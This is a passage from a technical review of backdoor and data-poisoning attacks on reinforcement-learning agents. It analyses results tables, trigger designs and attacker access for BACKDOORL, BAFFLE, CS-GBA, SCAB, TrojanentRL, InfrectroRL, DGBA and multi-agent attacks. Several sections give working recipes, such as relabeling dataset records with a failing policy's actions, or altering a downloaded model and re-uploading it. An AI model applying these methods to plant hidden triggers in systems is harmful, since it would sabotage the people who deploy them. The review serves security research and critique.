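The simplest way to lose is to do nothing, which amounts to a preset action. *BACKDOORL* compares doing nothing with a policy trained to lose, and the trained policy lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps. The gap was largest in a race between humanoid robots, where the trained agent lost after 54 steps on average and the idle one after 110. It was smallest in a blocking game, where the trained agent lost after 63 steps and the idle one after 72. An idle robot can take longer to lose because it may be in its opponent's way. The experiment is one of the few direct comparisons between a preset action and a policy trained to fail, but it measures only speed, and the idle agent also lost.

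### How often the victim lost

The tests cover four games between simulated robots. Two are versions of Run to Goal, one with four-legged "ants" and one with humanoids. In both, the robots face each other and each tries to reach the finish line behind the other. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to run past another. In Sumo, a humanoid wins if the other falls first, provided the two have touched.

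| Game | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The remaining games were ties. According to the abstract of *BACKDOORL*, the victim's winning rate fell by 17% to 37%. These figures are percentage points. The rate fell by 17.2 points in Sumo and by 37.2 points in Run to Goal with humanoids. Relative to the victim's winning rate without the attack, the fall was between 52% and 79%.

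A victim can win less often without losing more often. In Run to Goal with humanoids, 69.3% of the triggered games were ties and the victim's losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8%, so the attacker's robot won less often with the backdoor than without it. *BACKDOORL* reports that losses increased by 4% to 33% across the four games, which is wrong for this one. In this game, the backdoor helps an attacker who only wants to stop the victim from winning, but not one who wants to win.

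Longer triggers usually worked better. In Run to Goal with ants, the victim won 40.9% of games after a 5-step trigger and 5.0% after a 100-step one. In You Shall Not Pass, it lost every game when the trigger lasted 30 steps or more. In Sumo, extending the trigger beyond 10 steps made little further difference. An opponent that stands still for 100 steps is easier to notice and also gives the victim a head start, so the opponent's behaviour alone is unlikely to explain the victim's lower win rates.

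The attack also needed a high poisoning rate. In the ant games, the victim still won 44.2% of triggered games at a 10% poisoning rate, not far below its normal rate. At a 40% poisoning rate, it won 26.0% of them.

### Poisoning a dataset with a bad agent's choices

In BAFFLE, an attack by Gong and colleagues, the attacker publishes a dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards, and the victim trains an agent on it using any offline algorithm. The attacker never trains the agent or plays against it during training.

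Two simpler methods do not work well. Adding the trigger to a record of a good action and lowering its reward teaches the agent to avoid that action, but not which bad action to take instead. Searching the dataset for low-reward actions may not turn up very harmful ones, because the data usually come from reasonably competent policies.

BAFFLE gets its bad actions from a policy trained for the purpose:

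1. The attacker takes an ordinary offline algorithm and reverses its objective, so that it learns from the dataset to minimise the return. This requires no access to the environment.
2. The attacker selects records at random, usually 10% of the dataset.
3. For each selected record, the attacker gives the state to the return-minimising policy and notes the action it chooses.
4. The attacker adds the trigger to the state, replaces the recorded action with the bad one, and sets the reward to the 75th percentile of all rewards in the clean dataset.
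5. The altered records take the place of the originals, so the size of the dataset stays the same.

Suppose one record shows the car keeping to its lane on the country road. The return-minimising policy would steer left into the traffic. In the poisoned dataset, the same view has a small white patch in the corner, the recorded action is "steer left", and the reward is higher than three quarters of the rewards in the data.

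Gong and colleagues chose the 75th percentile because many very high rewards would look suspicious. A moderately high reward can be enough because the attacker relabels the action, as in Q-Incept. After the relabeled action, the dataset still shows what happened when the car kept to its lane, so steering left appears safe.

An agent may learn the bad action even without the reward. Gong and colleagues tested behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards. It learned the backdoor about as well as the other algorithms did, presumably because the records containing the trigger consistently showed harmful actions.

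### Why the bad agent learns from old data

Gong and colleagues argue that reversing the objective, so that the agent minimises its return, would not work in online training because the agent would fail at once. A walking robot, for instance, would fall over right after the start and never learn how to fail while walking at full speed. A backdoor attacker needs to know how to cause such later failures, because the trigger may appear at any time. An offline dataset contains states that several policies visited, so a return-minimising agent can learn to fail in many of them.

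The objection does not always hold, since the losing policy in *BACKDOORL* did learn online. In three of its four games, however, the trigger appeared at the start, where such an agent has the most practice at losing. An attacker with a simulator could also let a normal agent play for a random number of steps before the return-minimising agent takes over. The temporal-pattern attack on the cloud scheduler similarly reversed the rewards only after the trigger appeared.

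A weakness of learning offline is that the agent can only guess the effects of actions missing from the data. In Half-Cheetah, for example, the return-minimising agent scored −374, while the best clean agent scored 4,706. The task rewards forward movement and penalises backward movement, so a score of −374 means the agent barely ran backward. Much worse behaviour probably exists in this task, although Gong and colleagues assume that the agent's actions are the worst possible.

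When reviewers questioned their method's novelty, Gong and colleagues acknowledged that the idea of a separately trained failing agent came from *BACKDOORL*. They replied that implanting the backdoor by imitation would work poorly in their setting. When they tried it, the agent's normal performance in one walking task fell by about 43%.

### What the drops in return mean

Gong and colleagues tested four tasks. In Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, a simulated robot with one or two legs must move forward. In Carla-Lane, a car must stay in its lane without hitting other vehicles. The trigger for the robots sets three velocity readings to their median values, and the trigger for the car is a white patch covering less than 1% of the camera image. The researchers trained agents with nine offline algorithms on each poisoned dataset and ran 100 test episodes for each agent. The last two columns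 are averages over the nine algorithms at a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Task | Return, best clean agent | Return, return-minimising agent | Drop without trigger | Drop with a 20-step trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 252 | 9.6% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,706 | −374 | 0.3% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 3,596 | 137 | 3.0% | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane | 440 | −143 | 0.7% | 47.4% |

These are not simple percentages of the return. Gong and colleagues first rescale each return $R$ so that the return-minimising agent scores 0 and the best clean agent scores 1:

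$$R' = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

They then calculate the percentage drop in the rescaled return when the trigger appears. A drop of 100% would mean that the triggered agent did as badly as the return-minimising one. For example, the original return of the Half-Cheetah agent trained with the CQL algorithm fell from 4,700 to 1,710, a drop of 63.6%. Its rescaled return fell from 0.999 to 0.410, a drop of 58.9%.

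This rescaling makes sense when returns can be negative, but it exaggerates small changes in agents that were already bad. The SAC-off algorithm never learned Half-Cheetah. Its agent scored −300 without the trigger and −325 with it, which counts as a drop of 33.8%. In Carla-Lane, only three of the nine agents came close to the best clean agent's return of 440. They lost 35.5%, 36.1% and 9.1%, an average of 27%, while the 47.4% in the table depends heavily on agents that drove too badly for anyone to deploy.

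The Half-Cheetah average also seems to contain an error. The drop for the algorithm BEAR is listed as 78.9%, but its returns of 4,100 and 1,773 give 52.0%. Correcting this would lower the average from 53.9% to about 51%.

The introduction to *BAFFLE* describes a 20-step trigger as 5% of all timesteps. In the robot tasks the share is smaller, because episodes last 1,000 steps and 20 steps are only 2%. In Carla-Lane, an episode with a clean agent lasts about 200 steps on average, so the trigger is present for about 10% of the episode.

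Gong and colleagues also showed the trigger to clean agents to check that the trigger itself was not disrupting behaviour. When it appeared on every 20th step, clean agents lost 3.3% on average and poisoned agents lost 27.4%, so nearly all the damage came from the backdoor. Gong and colleagues did not test a dataset with random or preset actions in place of the return-minimising agent's choices, so the results don't show how much extra harm those choices caused.

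### Choosing better records and nearby bad actions

The reviewers of *BAFFLE* also objected that it picks the records to alter at random. In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) try to choose them more carefully and alter only 5% of the dataset.

Their attacker first trains a network on the clean data to estimate action values. For each record, the attacker calculates the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the network's estimate and the value suggested by the recorded reward and the next state:

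$$\left| r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right|$$

The attacker alters the 5% of records with the largest errors, because records with large errors change the network's estimates greatly.

The same network supplies the harmful actions. The attacker starts from the recorded action and repeatedly changes it a little in the direction that lowers its estimated value fastest:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

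Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and the attacker keeps the result within the range of permitted actions. If the action is a steering angle, the attacker might turn the wheel a few degrees at a time towards traffic.

The attacker deliberately stops after a limited number of steps, so the result is the worst action near the original one. Many offline algorithms discourage actions unlike those in the dataset. CQL, for instance, lowers their estimated values. The agent might therefore not learn an extremely bad action even if it comes with a high reward, and a milder one may do more harm.

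Unlike BAFFLE's return-minimising policy, this network is based on the assumption that the agent will act well afterwards, so the method does not account for a trigger that lasts more than one step.

The trigger also differs. The attacker picks a reading, such as the angle of a joint, that is strongly correlated with others, and sets it to its 95th percentile while leaving the others unchanged. Each reading is plausible by itself, but the combination is unusual. The altered record again gets a high reward, which is the maximum reward in the description of the method but the 75th percentile in the pseudocode.

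Zhao and colleagues compared the two attacks on three robot tasks and three algorithms: CQL, IQL and BCQ. BAFFLE had twice the poisoning rate, at 10%. These are the average returns, and lower is better for the attacker when the trigger is present:

| Task and algorithm | No trigger, BAFFLE | No trigger, CS-GBA | Every 10th step, BAFFLE | Every 10th step, CS-GBA | One 20-step trigger, BAFFLE | One 20-step trigger, CS-GBA |
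|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, CQL | 3,402 | 3,430 | 1,336 | 452 | 2,175 | 1,791 |
| Walker2D, IQL | 1,227 | 1,429 | 511 | 141 | 825 | 829 |
| Walker2D, BCQ | 2,052 | 2,035 | 1,081 | 372 | 2,015 | 1,169 |
| Half-Cheetah, CQL | 4,695 | 4,726 | 2,944 | 2,873 | 4,576 | 4,371 |
| Half-Cheetah, IQL | 4,641 | 4,672 | 3,367 | 2,395 | 4,527 | 4,467 |
| Half-Cheetah, BCQ | 4,591 | 4,607 | 3,569 | 3,288 | 4,484 | 4,425 |
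| Hopper, CQL | 951 | 1,941 | 29 | 33 | 786 | 1,256 |
| Hopper, IQL | 1,006 | 1,057 | 37 | 35 | 865 | 826 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 2,157 | 2,174 | 2,043 | 1,139 | 1,784 | 1,872 |

With a trigger on every 10th step, CS-GBA did more damage than BAFFLE in eight of the nine cases, often by a wide margin. Its advantage was smaller in other settings. With a trigger on every 20th step, for example, the Walker2D agent trained with CQL scored 3,166 under CS-GBA and 3,234 under BAFFLE, so neither attack did much damage. On Hopper, BAFFLE's CQL agent had the lower return, but it already performed poorly without the trigger, so a victim who tested it might have rejected it.

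Choosing the right records improved the attack most. With CQL and a trigger on every 10th step, the Walker2D agent scored 2,972 when the attacker chose the 5% of records at random and 452 when the attacker chose those with the largest errors. In Hopper, the scores were 1,031 and 33.

The evidence for CS-GBA's new way of finding bad actions is weaker. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of CS-GBA that generated the actions with BAFFLE's reversed objective instead. With a trigger on every 10th step, the reversed objective did less damage in Walker2D (a return of 994, against 452 for the new method) but more in Half-Cheetah (2,281 against 2,873). With a 20-step trigger, it did less damage in both tasks, although in theory a return-minimising policy should work best when the trigger lasts. CQL's penalty on unusual actions may be the reason. The results are single averages with no measure of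 spread, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Altering more of the influential records made the agents perform worse even without the trigger. When Zhao and colleagues raised the rate from 5% to 10%, the Walker2D agent's return without the trigger fell from 3,430 to 2,382, and the Hopper agent's fell from 1,941 to 937. The records that matter most for the backdoor probably also matter for learning the task.

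### One long trigger or many short ones

An attacker who can show the trigger for only 20 steps has to decide whether to use them all at once. Gong and colleagues tested both options. These are the average drops in rescaled return:

| Task | Every 10th step | Every 50th step | One 20-step trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 45.8% | 28.3% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 36.2% | 12.9% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 59.9% | 14.9% | 64.7% |
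| Carla-Lane | 20.1% | 5.2% | 47.4% |

In the robot tasks, a long trigger lasting 20 steps in a row did far more damage than a trigger on every 50th step, which also adds up to 20 steps. The long trigger even did more damage than a trigger on every 10th step, which adds up to 100 steps. Episodes are shorter in Carla-Lane, so a trigger on every 10th step adds up to about 20 steps there, and the long trigger did more than twice as much damage.

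This fits BAFFLE's use of a return-minimising policy, whose first move may do little harm unless the trigger lasts, as in the two-state example.

Zhao and colleagues compared one long trigger with scattered triggers that also totaled 20 steps. The long trigger did more damage in 11 of 12 comparisons in Walker2D and Hopper, but in Half-Cheetah the scattered triggers did more damage for all three algorithms and both attacks.

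Both groups ran BAFFLE on a Half-Cheetah agent trained with CQL at the same poisoning rate, so their returns can be set side by side:

| Experiment | No trigger | Every 10th step | Every 50th step | One 20-step trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 4,700 | 3,048 | 4,348 | 1,710 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4,695 | 2,944 | 4,338 | 4,576 |

The results are almost identical except for the long trigger. A normal agent earns about 4.7 points per step, so it would lose 94 points if it earned nothing for 20 steps. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the long trigger reduced the reward by 119 points, which suggests that the robot recovered almost as soon as the trigger disappeared. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, it reduced the reward by 2,990 points, which is more than a normal agent earns in 600 steps. The robot must often have ended up in a position it couldn't get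 out of, such as lying on its back.

Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but small differences in the bad policy could matter. The attack ruins the episode if 20 bad steps are just enough to turn the robot over, but does almost nothing if they fall slightly short. The Half-Cheetah results therefore don't show which kind of trigger is better.

The figures suggest that a long trigger works better if it can push the agent into a state from which it cannot recover. It can easily do this in the standard versions of Hopper and Walker2D, where an episode ends when the robot falls. If the agent always recovers, scattered triggers seem to work better because each one causes a new disturbance. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, each scattered trigger lasted only one step but reduced the Half-Cheetah agent's reward by about 18 points, or nearly four steps' worth.

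If an agent has memory, a brief trigger can have the same effect as a long one. The victim in *BACKDOORL*, for example, keeps playing to lose after the opponent has stopped showing the trigger.

### Teams of agents

In a cooperative team, the agents share one reward, and each usually observes only part of the environment. The harm from one agent's action depends on what its teammates do at the same time.

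*MARNet* (Chen, Zheng and Gong, 2022) extended backdoors from single agents to such teams. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, divides the attack into designing a trigger, replacing the agents' actions and changing their rewards. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2022), the attacker changes the environment to show the trigger and makes the agents take the worst actions suggested by an expert model. The harmful action therefore comes from a network that has learned the task well, much as in CS-GBA.

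A common training method for teams makes such a choice easier than it might seem. With five agents and ten actions each, there are 100,000 joint actions to compare. QMIX, the algorithm that Chen, Qiu and Zhang use, gives each agent $i$ its own value estimate $Q_i$ and combines them into a team value so that

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{total}}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0$$

Raising one agent's value can therefore never lower the team's value. This property is meant to let each agent find its part of the best joint action by itself, but it also means that if every agent takes the action with its lowest $Q_i$, the team gets the lowest estimated value. An attacker who controls the whole team needs only 50 comparisons to find this joint action. The estimates for bad actions may still be inaccurate, for the same reasons as in a single agent.

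Chen, Qiu and Zhang deal mainly with the trigger. Their attacker controls one agent in the team after deployment and, as in *BACKDOORL*, must use that agent's actions to activate the backdoors in its teammates. The teammates may not observe those actions, and repeating the trigger until one does would be conspicuous, so the attacker trains a separate policy to time the trigger.

To do this, the attacker needs a measure of how much the trigger has changed what the teammates observe. The method uses two networks that turn an observation $o$ into a list of numbers. One network, $\bar{E}$, never changes. The other, $E$, learns to copy its output, but only on observations from normal episodes. The distance between the two outputs,

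$$d(o) = \lVert E(o) - \bar{E}(o) \rVert$$

is therefore small for familiar observations and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones. The trigger policy earns the average distance over all teammates at the next step, minus a fixed cost each time it uses the trigger. It learns to act when its teammates' observations will change the most, including several steps later.

The attacker then trains the teammates to behave abnormally when they receive such observations. During training, the attacker can change the team's reward and the agents' actions, but not their observations or the networks' parameters. The attack has no single target action. Chen, Qiu and Zhang criticise Kiourti and colleagues' attack for using a preset action, because an agent that departs from its normal behaviour will not necessarily fail its task. They report that a few trigger actions were enough, and that their attack damaged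 teamwork more than earlier methods did. The same researchers describe the approach again in a journal article, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (2026).

Other attackers put the backdoor in only one member of the team. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) uses a pattern of behaviour spread over space and time as the trigger, and the attacker controls how long the misbehaviour lasts. The backdoored agent finds its own harmful actions by learning from a reversed reward. The attacker also adjusts the reward to favour behaviour that disrupts the whole team, because the teammates of an agent that only plays badly might still win without it. In a combat environment based on the video game StarCraft, the attack had a success rate of 91.6%, and performance changed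 by 3.7% when the trigger was absent.

*BLAST* (2025) describes a related attack, whose effect *BehaviorGuard* attributes to a "unilateral filter" that helps the one backdoored agent affect its clean teammates quickly. In these attacks, the worst action for the backdoored agent is the one that harms the team most, which may not be the one that would get the agent itself killed soonest.

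## What access does each strategy need, and what does it cost?

An attacker has to put the backdoor into the agent before deployment, and somebody has to show the agent the trigger afterwards. Most of the attacks described so far assume a lot of access before deployment. Control over training usually ends when the victim takes the agent away, but a backdoor preserves some control after that, so *Fox in the Henhouse* goes too far when it argues that an attacker with that much access would hardly need a backdoor. Still, the more access an attack requires, the fewer people can carry it out.

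The table orders the attacks roughly from the most control over training to the least.

| What the attacker controls | Attack | Strategy | What somebody must do at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole training run | BACKDOORL | Worst action | Make certain moves as the agent's opponent |
| The whole training run | DGBA | Preset action | Put a printed patch on the floor |
| The environment's outputs | TrojDRL, BadRL | Preset action | Alter the agent's observations |
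| Recorded episodes | SleeperNets, Q-Incept | Preset action | Alter the agent's observations |
| A published dataset | BAFFLE, CS-GBA | Worst action | Alter sensor readings or camera images |
| A simulator | Daze | Preset action | Hang a sign in view of the camera |
| A supplied opponent | SCAB | Preset sequence of actions | Make certain moves as the agent's opponent |
| A software component | TrojanentRL | Preset action | Alter the agent's observations |
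| The finished model | InfrectroRL | Preset action | Alter the agent's observations |

### How much of the training the attacker controls

The attacker in *BACKDOORL* builds the entire policy and hands it over. Kiourti and colleagues' random-action attack also needs a high level of access, because the attacker always replaces the agent's actions. Their weak attacker changes only observations and rewards, and can work from inside the environment. BadRL's main version makes the same kinds of changes as Kiourti and colleagues' strong attacker, including replacing actions. Cui and colleagues also tested a less successful version of BadRL that does not replace actions.

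SleeperNets and Q-Incept edit recorded episodes stored on the victim's machine. According to *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the attacker often needs malware that can reach the machine's memory. Gaining this access may therefore be harder than supplying a tampered environment, although the two attacks come lower in the table.

The attacker in BAFFLE doesn't access the victim's machine and finishes work before training begins. *Fox in the Henhouse* lists BAFFLE as needing access to the victim's observations and rewards in training, just like TrojDRL. This classification obscures a large practical difference, since far more people can publish a dataset than can interfere with a training run in progress.

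Daze needs only a simulator that the victim chooses to use. The attacker must first write one accurate enough that agents trained in it work in the real world. Writing it could take far more effort than any of the computation, and the experiments don't measure that effort.

### Supplying an opponent

Developers often train agents alongside agents that others have built. A self-driving car, for example, may practise among simulated drivers from an outside supplier. In the supply-chain backdoor attack (SCAB), described in *Fox in the Henhouse*, the attacker supplies one of these outside agents. The supplied agent makes only legal moves and can't read or change the victim's observations, rewards or network.

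In SCAB, the supplied agent usually plays to win but occasionally shows the trigger, which is four timesteps of doing nothing. If the victim responds with the attacker's chosen sequence of actions, the supplied agent plays badly for a while, so the victim earns extra reward from the game itself. Daze also relies on genuine rewards, but it punishes the victim for ignoring the trigger instead of rewarding it for obeying.

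The researchers chose the sequences to do as much damage as possible. In Pong, the victim moves down four times. In Boxing, and in Surround, where players must avoid crashing into walls, it takes no action for four timesteps. The sequence never varies with the state, so SCAB is a preset-action attack.

The tests used two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, and networks with and without an LSTM memory. At each normal step of training, the supplied agent had a 3% chance of starting the trigger. In the table, the return drop is how much the victim's return fell when its opponent spent 30% of timesteps on the trigger.

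| Game and network | Success, PPO | Success, DQN | Return drop, PPO | Return drop, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, no memory | 34.4% | 31.4% | 39% | 34% |
| Pong, memory | 48.0% | 39.0% | 74% | 61% |
| Boxing, no memory | 35.0% | 33.8% | 35% | 28% |
| Boxing, memory | 91.3% | 86.5% | 84% | 66% |
| Surround, no memory | 67.3% | 53.4% | 44% | 37% |
| Surround, memory | 83.2% | 84.4% | 92% | 86% |

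In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the attack's success rate averaged 57% across twelve combinations and passed 90% in only one, although the abstract gives a success rate above 90% and a return drop of 80%. The large drops in return depended on very frequent triggers. When the opponent spent 5% of timesteps on the trigger, the Boxing agent with memory, trained with PPO, lost only 9% of its return. Even at 30%, the average return stayed above zero in all twelve cases, so the victim still outscored its opponent on average.

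The attack's average success rate was 72% against agents with memory and 43% against agents without it, even though the latter still received the ten latest frames, enough to hold the whole trigger and the response. *Fox in the Henhouse* suggests that memory helps the attack because the reward for obeying comes later, and an agent that can track long-term effects more easily learns to link the two.

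The attack also worsened normal play in some tests. Without the trigger, a Pong agent with PPO and no memory had a return of 18.9 if never attacked, 15.3 after an attack at the 3% setting, and 12.2 at 5%. Attacked and clean training statistics matched most closely at a 1% setting, at which only a third of triggers worked in Pong. In Simple Push, a game with continuous actions, the attack succeeded in 78.0% of trials at the 3% setting, but the return without the trigger fell from −24.4 to −42.7.

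*Fox in the Henhouse* also compares SCAB with two attacks that need much more access, on the Boxing agent with memory and PPO:

| Attack | Success | Return, no trigger | Return, 5% triggers | Return, 30% triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 99.1% | 85.3 | 63.7 | 6.7 |
| BACKDOORL | 93.6% | 81.3 | 67.3 | 14.3 |
| SCAB | 91.3% | 82.6 | 75.1 | 13.1 |

The three attacks had similar results, but this combination suited SCAB best. All three aimed for four timesteps of inaction, so BACKDOORL did not use its usual policy, which is trained to lose. The comparison therefore covers different kinds of access but only one strategy.

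The attacker also needs slightly more access than the threat model suggests. The supplied agent must track its own rewards and switch between ways of playing, which an ordinary network file does not do. The victim must therefore accept a program, which the researchers list as a limitation.

### Compromising a component of the training software

Developers also build their training programs from public libraries. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrojanentRL, in which the attacker compromises one library component, the rollout buffer. The buffer stores observations, actions and rewards until the agent learns from them, and developers rarely inspect it. As evidence that attacks through libraries happen, the paper cites torchtriton, a malicious package that attackers passed off as part of the machine learning library PyTorch.

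Any agent trained with the compromised buffer acquires the backdoor, even if the developer retrains from scratch or changes the network's design. If the backdoor instead came in a model from a dishonest supplier, the developer can get rid of it by discarding that model and training a new one.

In TrojanentRL, the attacker never enters the victim's own code, but the malicious component can still alter observations and rewards. Vyas and colleagues compare the result to Kiourti and colleagues' weak preset-action attack. TrojanentRL therefore makes it easier to get malicious code into the training run, but once there, the code can do much the same things as in that earlier attack.

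### Changing a finished model

InfrectroRL, the second attack from Vyas and colleagues, requires no training, no training data and no access to the environment. The attacker downloads a trained model, changes some of its parameters and uploads it again under a similar name. When the trigger appears, the agent takes one preset action.

InfrectroRL's attacker has very little access to the training but complete access to the network, and can choose every parameter, as BACKDOORL's attacker can. InfrectroRL comes last in the first table because far more people can download and re-upload a public model than can persuade a victim to outsource its training.

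Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games. Normal performance is the backdoored agent's return when the trigger is absent, as a share of a clean agent's return.

| Game | Success, TrojanentRL | Success, InfrectroRL | Return drop, TrojanentRL | Return drop, InfrectroRL | Normal performance, TrojanentRL | Normal performance, InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.2% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
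| Breakout | 29.9% | 99.9% | 40.8% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 31.3% | 100% | 70.9% | 100% | 89.5% | 85.2% |
| Space Invaders | 23.5% | 100% | 77.9% | 73.4% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 96.7% | 100% | 98.7% | 97.6% | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 100% | 92.2% | 75.6% | 91.3% | 94.4% |

InfrectroRL produced the target action almost every time, but a higher success rate did not always mean more harm. In Space Invaders, TrojanentRL caused a slightly larger drop in return, although its success rate was less than a quarter of InfrectroRL's. The target action in that game may not be very harmful, and the actions the TrojanentRL agent took instead were no better.

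Vyas and colleagues also varied InfrectroRL's target action in four games and found similar returns whichever action they chose. They suggest that repeating any one action drives the agent into a corner or leaves it in one place. If so, an attacker who can keep the trigger on gains little in these games by working out which action is worst. The result does not show whether the same is true of brief triggers.

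TrojanentRL's low success rates in three games are hard to explain. The attack altered 0.020% to 0.025% of training samples, about the same share as Kiourti and colleagues, whose agents took the target action in at least 99% of triggered states in the same games. Vyas and colleagues report similarly low success rates for TrojDRL. Their figures for TrojDRL's normal performance match those of Cui and colleagues to two decimal places in all four games both groups report, so Vyas and colleagues may have reused figures from tests with a much lower poisoning rate. The return drops for TrojDRL in Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders also differ between the two papers by exactly 50, 70 and 40 percentage points, which may be a copying error in one of them. The claim that TrojanentRL matches or beats TrojDRL is therefore uncertain.

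For InfrectroRL, Vyas and colleagues also prove a limit on how much normal performance the attack can cost. The limit compares the original policy $\pi$ with a version $\pi_p$ that lacks the connections the attack disables:

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_p)| \le 2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\delta$ bounds how differently the environment moves from one state to the next under the two policies, $B$ measures how strongly the disabled connections affect the action, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the policy's actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first term alone is 19,800 × $\delta$ × $r_{\max}$. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the expected returns of any two policies differ by at most 100 × $r_{\max}$, so the limit is informative only when $\delta$ is below about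 0.005. The proof is also for a simple network with one hidden layer and continuous actions, unlike the networks that play Atari games. The measured scores are therefore better evidence of stealth than the theorem.

### Showing the trigger to a deployed agent

An attacker who plants a backdoor during training may still be unable to activate it later. The researchers wrote the trigger directly into the agent's observations in most of the experiments, which a real attacker can do only by breaking into the agent's sensors or software.

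BAFFLE requires very little access during training but quite a lot at deployment. Its robot trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values, which an attacker can't do with a sticker. Its car trigger is a white patch that stays in the top-left corner of the camera image. Gong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a small sign on the road instead, but the sign would move across the image as the car approached.

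BadRL requires even more from the attacker at that stage. To use the trigger only when it would do the most harm, the attacker has to see each state, estimate its attack value and alter the observation before the agent acts.

BACKDOORL and SCAB plant backdoors that respond to an opponent's moves, so any player who knows the trigger can use it without hacking anything. The player loses time while making the trigger moves, but this had little effect in Surround, where a SCAB opponent's average return against a clean agent stayed between 9.6 and 9.9 however often it used the trigger.

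Physical triggers also require no break-in, but the agent's input may differ each time they appear. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, studied this problem with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot steered by a camera and a laser scanner (LiDAR). An attacker can put a printed patch on the floor in view of the camera but cannot control the laser readings. The policy combines the camera image with those readings, so its input varies even when the patch is the same.

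The DGBA attack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce many versions of its patch for training instead of relying on a single fixed pattern. The attacker concentrates on the 5% of training steps where the chosen action turned out much better or worse than expected. The target actions are turning left, turning right, driving straight ahead and stopping.

Huang and colleagues trained the policies in simulation and tested them on the real robot. Normal success is the share of patch-free trials in which the robot reached its goal without a collision. Attack success is the share of trials with the patch in which the robot carried out the target behaviour.

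| Attack | Normal success, PPO | Attack success, PPO | Normal success, TRPO | Attack success, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

These results are more informative than the recorded Daze demonstrations, which had no reported success rate. They also show how much weaker a backdoor can be outside a simulator. But the laser readings may not fully explain why the earlier attacks failed. The TurtleBot3 uses continuous actions to set its speed and turning rate, and SleeperNets had already done badly on simulated robots with continuous actions in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, even though the attacker could alter observations freely.

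Huang and colleagues' experiments also differ from their stated threat model, in which the attacker can only add visual triggers to a small share of the training data. In the experiments, the attacker starts with a trained policy and adjusts its network directly towards the target action. This requires control of the training run, so DGBA is near the top of the first table.

Direct control doesn't explain all of DGBA's advantage. When Huang and colleagues used a single patch instead of varied ones and kept the rest of the procedure, attack success with PPO fell to 43.4%, below BadRL's. Choosing training steps at random reduced it to 51.6%, and leaving out simulated changes in lighting, size and viewpoint reduced it to 56.7%. Doubling the poisoning rate to 10% raised attack success only to 88.7%.

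It is less clear why varied patches help. Huang and colleagues argue that training on many patches makes the attack less sensitive to the laser readings. If $\ell(p,s)$ measures how far the robot's response to patch $p$ is from the target when the laser readings are $s$, they claim that averaging over patches gives a variance no larger than that of any fixed patch. The general rule is weaker:

$$\text{Var}_s\left(\mathbb{E}_p[\ell(p,s)]\right) \le \mathbb{E}_p\left[\text{Var}_s(\ell(p,s))\right]$$

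The mixture's loss varies no more than a single patch's does on average, but one particular patch's loss could vary less. For example, if one patch always gives a loss of 1 and another gives 0 or 2 depending on the readings, their average is 0.5 or 1.5, which varies more than the first patch's loss. A simpler explanation is that an agent trained on many patches tolerates differences in how the camera sees the one the attacker prints. No experiment varies the laser readings independently, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

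### Five kinds of cost

The next table compares one attack from most of the access categories. It also includes BadRL because that attack needs to alter unusually few steps. TrojanentRL does not have its own row because its training overhead is close to TrojDRL's.

| Attack | Strategy | Poisoning rate | Extra networks | Simulator or data needed | Change to rewards | Triggers at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
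| BACKDOORL | Worst action | Weak at 10% in one game, stronger at 40% | A winning policy and a losing policy | A copy of the game | None, because the victim learns by imitation | One, lasting 5 to 100 steps |
| DGBA | Preset action | 5% of steps | A patch generator | A simulator that matches the robot | None, because the attacker adjusts the policy directly | One printed patch |
| TrojDRL | Preset action | 0.025% of steps | None | The victim's training environment | +1 or −1 in place of the real reward | Every step until failure |
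| BadRL | Preset action, timed for harm | 0.002% to 0.003% of steps | A policy with action values | A simulator of the clean task | Plus or minus the smallest positive reward | 0.5% to 4.9% of steps |
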